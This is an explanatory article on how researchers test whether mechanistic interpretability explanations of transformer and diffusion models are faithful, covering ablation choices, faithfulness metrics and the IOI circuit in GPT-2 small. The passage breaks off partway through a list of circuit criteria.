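# Testing whether an explanation of a generative model's internals is faithful

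## What an explanation of a model's internals claims, and what faithfulness means

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other data. Engineers choose its architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down what any of these numbers is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by naming parts of the network and stating what each part contributes to the output. These statements may be wrong, so researchers check them by predicting how altering the named parts will change the output, altering those parts while the model runs (an intervention), and comparing the actual output with the prediction.

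### How a transformer produces a token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one further token at a time. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and at every position in the text the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer adds to that vector twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some steps that rescale the vector:

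h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the current position's query with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

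After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore remove one head's output and see how the logits change. But later heads and MLPs compute from earlier outputs, so removing one output also changes later ones.

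An image diffusion model starts from noise and runs a denoising network over it in several steps, with a text prompt guiding each step. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov studied one such model, FLUX.1 schnell, in *DifFRACT* (2026). In its first 19 blocks, image patches and prompt tokens have separate streams that interact through shared attention. The researchers judge an intervention by the finished image.

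### Four kinds of explanation

Explanations of internals assert different things, and the test has to fit the assertion.

The claim in a circuit explanation is that certain parts of a model, and the connections between them, carry out a task. The usual example is the induction circuit, which predicts C after the tokens A B C A B. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the later B, a head in the second layer matches that information and raises the logit for C. If this explanation is correct, removing either head should impair the behaviour, and the two heads should be able to produce it with little help from the rest of the network.

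Other explanations hold that the activation at some place in the model represents a variable, such as whether a statement is true, and that later layers use its value. If such an explanation is correct, changing the activation should alter the model's output in a specific way, not just damage it. For example, if we copy the activation from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, the model should answer as though the false statement were true.

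A decomposition divides a model's whole computation, or one layer of it, into simpler pieces. The pieces may be parts of the weight matrices or directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the decomposition is faithful, the pieces together should work like the original, and on any given input the model should work without the pieces marked as inactive.

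Some explanations are in words, such as "this feature is active on text about hospitals". Some methods take these words from the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, for instance, multiplies a middle layer's activation by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. Other methods train a language model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues warn that this language model may reconstruct the original prompt and infer the answer from it. In that case, the researcher learns nothing about the activation's contents beyond the prompt, even if the answer is correct.

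Every explanation needs a stated range. A circuit may cover a single prompt or a task, meaning a dataset of prompts. Each diagram by Mazur and colleagues has a narrower range still, explaining a single feature at one layer, stream, position and denoising step. An explanation that succeeds within its stated range may still fail outside it, and such a failure does not refute the explanation.

### Faithful and plausible

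Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful account of how the model reached it, and believes the account.

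Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights "important" words in the input, choosing random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights and distrust those with odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its outputs.

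Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as correct. A faithful explanation must cover the model's mistakes too, and human expectations about what the model should do push the score towards measuring plausibility.

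They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so on some inputs it won't match the model's behavior, and a critic who searches long enough will find such an input. A strict yes-or-no standard would therefore reject nearly every explanation. They propose grading faithfulness by model and task or by region of the input space, but leave it to others to devise the scale.

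One assumption behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is too lenient for work on internals because, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms. For example, one program might multiply small numbers by looking up the product in a stored table, and another by adding repeatedly. Someone who explains both as repeated addition will predict every output correctly but be wrong about the program that uses the table. An intervention exposes the error. If we change the running total from 6 to 7 after the second addition in 3 × 4, the adding program returns 13, but the table program has no running total to change. Mechanistic faithfulness is the stricter requirement that an explanation match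 the computation itself, and so also predict what happens when someone alters the internal parts.

Even a successful intervention may not show what part of a model represents. Lee and colleagues describe an imaginary English-to-Spanish translator trained on data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that causes the translator to use the masculine article could represent "doctor" or "male", and no sentence resembling the training data can show which. The difference matters because a model that infers sex from profession is biased, while one that only expresses a sex stated in the sentence is not. Telling the two apart requires unfamiliar inputs, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations to hold outside the data that suggested them and to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could in principle prove them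 wrong.

### Decodable and used

Many explanations begin with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses the property.

Suppose a model rates film reviews, and its activation at some layer consists of two numbers, (*a*, *t*). The number *a* is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and *t* is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The later layers compute the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad" as 3*a* + 0*t*. For "The film was dull", the activation is (−1, +1) and the logit difference is −3. A probe can recover the tense of every review from the activation, but the later layers don't use tense to compute the rating. Setting *t* to zero leaves the logit difference at −3, whereas setting *a* to zero changes it to 0.

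Real networks show the same pattern. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained pre-transformer sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense pairs, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the ordinary version of that encoder started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

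Amnesic probing, proposed in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activation and measuring the effect on the main task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a finer version to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activation that a truth probe takes as input into sparse-autoencoder features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent,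 and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

The contrast shrinks to 12 per cent against 8.5 per cent on statements not used in the ranking. The shared features also had an advantage, because they had to score well on sensitivity to enter their group. Even so, closeness to the probe was a poor guide to what the model used.

Sometimes an intervention contradicts what a probe suggested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter language model that, at one stage of training, chooses the right name less often than chance. A direction in its activations encodes whether a name has already appeared, and that direction looked like a possible cause of the errors. If it were, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers subtracted four times as much.

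Barez and colleagues do not accept unchanged performance after a removal as proof that the model doesn't use the removed information, because the model may hold the same information in a second place or reach the output by another route. Removal is also imprecise, and can leave some of the property behind or remove neighbouring information with it.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues put numbers on three properties that an explanation may claim for the parts it names. Let S be those parts and B the behaviour, represented by a set of prompts. M is a score for the behaviour on one prompt, such as the logit difference between the right and a wrong token, and E[M] is its average over the prompts. To ablate a part is to replace its activation with a reference value (zero, for instance, or an average). In slightly simplified notation:

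Necessity = 1 − E[M with S ablated] / E[M in the intact model]

Sufficiency = E[M with everything outside S ablated] / E[M in the intact model]

Specificity = |s(S, B)| / sum of |s(S, B′)| over all behaviours B′ tested

Here s is the average drop in M from ablating S, and the behaviours in the last sum include the target B and a set of controls.

Suppose a model completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and an explanation attributes this to three attention heads. Over many such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 4.0 on average. Ablating the three heads reduces this difference to 1.0, so necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75. Ablating everything except those heads leaves a difference of 2.4, so sufficiency is 2.4/4.0 = 0.60. Ablating the three heads therefore lowers the target score by 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. If it also lowers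 the score for verb agreement by 0.5 and the score for closing quotation marks by 0.25, specificity is 3.0/(3.0 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.80.

The scores can differ for good reasons. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Necessity can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If ablation had driven the logit difference to −1.0, the formula would have given 1.25. Specificity depends on which control behaviours are measured alongside the target. With no controls it is always 1, and with four behaviours disturbed equally it is 0.25. Because s averages over prompts before the formula takes the absolute value, an intervention that raises a control score on half the prompts and lowers it by as much on the other half is counted as having no effect on that control.

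These numbers mean little without a comparison. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests on random sets of parts of the same size. If three random heads had a necessity of 0.70, the 0.75 above would be only slightly better than a random choice.

The survey's appendix also describes a different test of sufficiency, which runs the model on an input that lacks the relevant information, inserts the activations of S from an input that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. In this test the parts downstream of S can respond to the insertion, whereas in the formula they stay at their reference values. The two tests can therefore disagree, so calling a circuit "sufficient" is ambiguous unless the test is specified. Circuits that are small, necessary and sufficient are rare. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of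 behavioural variance, but they cite no measurements for this figure.

### A framework of five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose judging work of this kind on five dimensions. Causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Attribution faithfulness is how well the importance scores a method assigns to parts match the effects of intervening on those parts. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the named parts account for. Stability is whether a finding holds under a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased prompt. Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors.

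They want researchers to report all five. The fifth cannot replace the others because, as the example of the misleading highlights shows, an explanation may help its users and still misdescribe the model. Some of the proposed metrics are less strict than the names of their dimensions imply. One measure of completeness, behavioural coverage, is the proportion of prompts on which ablating S changes the score by at least a threshold τ. A single head with a modest effect on every prompt could reach full coverage even if other parts of the model accounted for most of the score.

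Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones, and that thresholds such as τ may have no theoretical basis, so researchers would have to calibrate them by experiment. They also note that testing all five dimensions takes many resources, perhaps too many for large studies, and that the human tests are slow and subjective. Results also depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. They offer the framework as a starting point for common standards.

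## Choosing the intervention and the measure

Necessity and sufficiency scores compare an intact model with an altered one, so they depend on how researchers alter the model and what they measure afterwards. Seemingly minor changes to either can turn a good score into a poor one. The best-documented example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

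### The indirect object identification task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Averaged over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's.

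The corrupted version keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer. Researchers call these ABC sentences.

The proposed circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit. The circuit also contains two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit for "Mary".

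To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over ABC sentences. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads have no role in the circuit, and left the MLPs unchanged. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

### Which parts to alter

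Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, break such a test down into six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to alter whole parts, single connections or entire paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
- whether to remove the relevant information or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

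They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made all six choices alike.

Researchers have divided models into layers, heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. Coarse units need fewer tests, but one layer or head may have several functions, and altering the whole unit can't separate them. Fine units allow more precise claims but require many more tests, and altering each unit has a smaller effect.

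Some researchers get larger effects by altering several units at once, which makes the result harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored groups of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as when they restored the layers one at a time and added up the effects. The layers may work together, or restoring them jointly may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers.

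The next choice is whether to alter nodes, edges or paths. Altering a node, such as a head, changes what every later part receives from it, while altering an edge changes what only one later part receives. Only an edge test addresses the claim that head A matters because head B reads its output, since altering the node also affects every other part that reads A. A path test isolates a whole chain from input to output, which makes it the most specific of the three, but it is rarely practical. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths, even if we ignore token positions.

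A circuit may also include a component only at certain token positions. The IOI circuit includes a Name Mover Head only at the last token, where the head has its role. Keeping the head active at every position would test a larger circuit than the one proposed. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend testing a circuit as it was proposed, with edge ablations if it consists of edges, and position by position if it names positions.

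Researchers who corrupt the prompt must also choose which words to change. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found one of the three Name Mover Heads by restoring heads one at a time and measuring the logit difference. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every method they tried found all three. Each corruption removes different information and so traces a different part of the computation. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions.

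### What value to insert

A small example shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose a head outputs a single number *h*, equal to 6 when the right name is Mary and 4 when it is John. Later layers compute the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as 3(*h* − 5), which gives 3 on a Mary prompt and −3 on a John prompt. Here is what happens to the Mary prompt:

| Ablation | Value of *h* | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
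|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | −15 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Resample, from a John prompt | 4 | −3 |

Zero ablation needs no reference data and removes everything the head contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. But later layers may rely on that constant part. In the example, they are calibrated for *h* near 5, so zero ablation pushes the model strongly towards "John" on every prompt, including those where John is right. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and chose mean ablation instead.

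Mean ablation removes what varies across a reference set and keeps what is constant, so the result depends on the reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC sentences, and did so within each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. One drawback of mean ablation is that the model may never produce the average itself, as with *h* = 5 above.

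Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model produced on another prompt, so it also brings in information from that prompt. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on Pythia-2.8B with prompts about which of three sports a player plays. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves about 33 per cent of answers correct, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling from prompts about players of a different sport leaves none correct, because the inserted activations favour a wrong sport. A drop in performance under resampling therefore reflects both the loss of correct information and the addition of wrong information.

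If the other prompt closely matches the original, resampling also preserves everything the two share, so a circuit can score well without including the parts that handle the shared content. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models trained to have few non-zero weights. In its early experiments, good scores were much easier to reach with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and less complete.

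Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, the vectors that represent those words when they enter the model. Noise doesn't require a matching prompt of equal length, but it can lead to different conclusions than swapping words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise. The peak was two to five times as high as when they replaced the subject with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable match exists, because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

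### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for a single standard. They ask how well the model could have performed without a given part, and distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike any training input. Only deletion reflects the part's importance. To minimise spoofing, they replace the part's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

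a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M with the part set to a, M)]

Here L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from those of the original model M (KL divergence, for example), and E is the average over the task's prompts. Gradient descent finds a good approximation to a*.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of a typical head or MLP did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because by construction no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant, but the size of the difference is informative. If the reasoning about spoofing is right, most of the damage in many earlier ablation studies came from the inserted value rather than the loss of the part.

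Li and Janson also searched for circuits automatically. When they scored circuits by optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29 per cent less damage than the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits did 84 to 85 per cent less damage than the manual one. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as support for their method, because the manual circuit came from a detailed study of the model. This reasoning holds only if the manual circuit is roughly right, which is what such scores are meant to test.

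A fitted constant can also improve the circuit's performance. If every prompt in the task calls for a name, the best constant can make names more likely in general. The result of optimal ablation therefore depends on the prompts, even though the method determines which value to insert for a given set of them.

Some ablation findings don't depend much on what replaces the removed activation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how a language model picks up off-by-one addition from examples in which every sum is one too high. When the researchers ablated the heads they held responsible, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whether they used zero, mean or prompt-specific replacement. Weaker signals vary more with the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, to find those that take over when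 others fail. The ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounts for which other heads are already missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement tried.

### Removing or restoring, inside or outside the circuit

Researchers can run the original prompt and insert corrupted activations, or run the corrupted prompt and insert original ones. In either case they can alter the circuit or its complement, meaning everything outside it. A correct circuit leads to a different prediction in each of the four cases:

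| Prompt | Inserted activations | Parts altered | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrupted | Circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Original | Circuit | The model succeeds |
| Original | Corrupted | Complement | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Original | Complement | The model still fails |

The first row is a test of necessity, which can mislead when components are redundant. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

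The second and third rows are the two versions of the sufficiency test, and the third is stricter. In the second, the original information can reach the output through connections outside the explanation, while in the third, if we corrupt every edge outside the circuit, it can travel only along the edges in the explanation. Even the stricter test can't detect a second mechanism that the explanation has missed, so researchers add tests of completeness and minimality.

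### What to measure

The logit difference is a common measure in circuit work. Zhang and Nanda favour it because it cancels effects common to both answers. A head that raises the logit of every name equally may matter for the sentence, but it doesn't favour "Mary" over "John". Its effect would show up in the probability of "Mary" but not in the logit difference.

Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could reduce it by at most 0.03. They only counted a head as harmful if it reduced the probability by at least about 0.027. One of the two Negative Name Mover Heads reduced it by 0.022, so they missed that head when they measured probability, but they found both when they measured the logit difference.

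The logit difference can also miss changes, because it involves only two tokens. If an ablation made "the" the most likely next word and lowered both names' logits by the same amount, the logit difference would stay the same. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it would detect this change, but it would also detect changes unrelated to the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore pairs KL divergence with accuracy.

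Accuracy is easy to understand but insensitive, because a logit difference can shrink from 4 to 0.1 without changing the answer. Accuracy also can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small gets 0 per cent on the arithmetic task in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), so if ablating a head doesn't lower the score, that doesn't show the head is irrelevant to arithmetic. Tasks with several correct answers need an adapted measure. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses prompts where a box may contain two objects, and checks whether both are among the model's two most likely tokens.

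Many studies also subtract a baseline, the score *m* of the model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness this way:

Faithfulness = E[*m*(circuit) − *m*(all ablated)] / E[*m*(full model) − *m*(all ablated)]

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, subtracting the ablated model's score from the other two gives (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 67 per cent, whereas the simple ratio gives 75 per cent. Apart from the circuit itself, the baseline run has to leave the same components intact as the circuit run. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the baseline run ablates all attention heads and all MLP neurons, but the circuit run leaves the heads and the first 16 layers intact, so an empty circuit could score above zero.

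Averaging can change the result more than any of this. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 2. We can average first and then divide:

(3 + 3 + 2) / (4 + 4 + 0.5) = 8 / 8.5 = 94 per cent

Or we can divide first and then average:

(75 + 75 + 400) / 3 = 183 per cent

The third prompt dominates the second calculation because the full model's value on that prompt is close to zero. The first calculation is more stable, but it hides the circuit's errors, which nearly cancel because the circuit is too weak on two prompts and far too strong on the third. Publishing the score for each prompt avoids both problems.

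### How the 87 per cent moved

Miller and colleagues rescored the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while varying these choices. Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions in the circuit, lowered the score further.

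Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions, so the edge test at those positions matches their claim most closely. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations gave scores below 0 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Scores were also higher when the subject came first in the prompt, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when the indirect object came first. They rose steadily with the number of ABC sentences used to compute the means. Dividing before averaging raised scores substantially, as in the example above.

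Even with the method fixed, the circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores can occur when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000 per cent. But outliers don't explain the spread in the middle half. The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

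These choices also do not shift scores in the same direction for every circuit, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one method to another. Miller and colleagues examined a published circuit in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. They found that ablating edges with resampled values would have weakened confidence in the circuit, while using mean values would have strengthened it.

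### How the ablation partly defines the task

These disagreements may arise because one ablation is right and the others distort the results. Miller and colleagues tested this on models whose workings are known. The program Tracr produces such models by compiling a written algorithm into the weights of a tiny transformer, so nobody has to infer the algorithm from the weights.

One Tracr model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the proportion of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An edge runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the position of each letter from this edge.

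Although we understand this model completely, zero ablation and resample ablation give different answers about whether the edge belongs to the circuit, and both answers describe the model correctly. Zero ablation destroys the position information and the model fails, so the edge belongs. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activations with those from another string, which preserves the position information because the third letter is still third. The model works as before, so the edge doesn't belong.

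This affected how well programs that search for circuits automatically appeared to perform. An earlier comparison had tested three such programs, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit that resampling requires, each program recovered it perfectly.

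They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't fully specify a task, and that the ablation supplies the rest. For IOI, researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. If they take it as given that a name comes next and are studying only what makes the model output the right one, they should use mean ablation. A faithfulness score therefore has no definite meaning without a description of the ablation.

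Since then, some researchers have begun to vary and report their choice of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures the effects of removing them and of patching them in both directions.

### Activations outside the normal range

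Any replacement can also produce a combination of activations that the model never produces by itself. Training did not shape how later layers respond to such a combination, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Zhang and Nanda found signs that adding noise to IOI prompts in GPT-2 small disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On ordinary prompts, the Name Mover Heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention brought the logit difference fully back after a word swap, to 1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise.

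Patching in values from real activations can still produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose a layer's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that some patch of this kind must leave the normal region unless the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take, as a rectangle aligned with the axes does.

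One study measured how far three interventions move a language model's activations from natural ones. It used the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance one cloud of points must travel to turn into another. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the study tested adding the average difference in activations between two conditions and replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it tested exchanging a learned subspace between prompts. In all three cases, the altered activations lay further from natural ones than natural activations lay from each other.

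Distance alone doesn't invalidate an experiment, because the output stays the same if later layers are insensitive to the direction in which an activation has moved. The change is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and is active only if the sum is positive, which never happens on normal inputs. A researcher takes the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives a sum of 0.5 and activates the third unit. The network switches to class A as predicted, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in classifying real members of class A.

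Such an intervention would appear to confirm the explanation. It may also do no visible damage on the prompts tested but change the output on others. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations. For methods that learn which subspace to exchange, they add a training penalty that pulls the altered activations towards natural ones with the same intended meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without reducing the intervention's success rate. They acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful movement from harmless.

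Two projects address that gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which the harmful interventions are known and scores detection methods against them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' outputs, flags unusual patches automatically. It fits a normal distribution to each part's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for the spread in each direction, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmful if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score.

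Both thresholds are doubtful. In a normal distribution with *d* dimensions, a typical point lies about √*d* from the mean by this measure, or about 28 for an activation of 768 numbers. Unless the software rescales the distance, nearly every natural activation would also exceed 2. Patching a part that matters should have a large effect, so a large effect can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a real mechanism.

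Researchers can also design the intervention to keep activations within their normal range. When activations for a series of values lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points that the model never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curve instead. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares the two routes in a language model whose activations encode the average of a range of numbers. Moving along the straight line produced predictions that matched no distribution of the intended kind, while moving along the curve kept them much closer to the target. To use this method, researchers need to know the shape of the normal region, which they can map for a single quantity such as an average but not yet for everything a layer encodes.

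## Testing a circuit

Once researchers have chosen an ablation and a measure, they can test a circuit in this order:

1. Write down the circuit, including the connections and token positions it covers.
2. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.
3. Ablate groups of the circuit's own parts, both in the circuit and in the full model, and check that the two scores fall together.
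4. Check that every part of the circuit contributes something.
5. Repeat the measurements on random circuits of various sizes.

### Tracing a circuit with path patching

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head IOI circuit by working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. Ablating a head can't show which later parts of the model use its output, so they developed path patching, which changes what one head sends to a chosen set of receivers. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives the receivers the inputs they would have got if the head's activation had come from another prompt. The change can reach the receivers through the residual stream and MLPs, but not through other heads. After the receivers, the model runs as usual.

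Wang and colleagues first made the logits the receiver. Patching three late heads, the Name Mover Heads, sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others, the Negative Name Mover Heads, raised it. They then made the Name Mover Heads' queries the receiver and found four heads that influence where the Name Mover Heads attend. When they patched all four, the Name Mover Heads attended more to "John". They then traced back another step and found the heads that detect the repeated name.

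Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not what either head does. Wang and colleagues claim that Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95 per cent of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They did not have time to run similar checks on some other heads, so they did not test how the heads that detect a repeated name recognise the match.

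### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the finished circuit. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over the task's prompts when everything outside C is ablated, and C∖K is the circuit without the set of parts K.

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.

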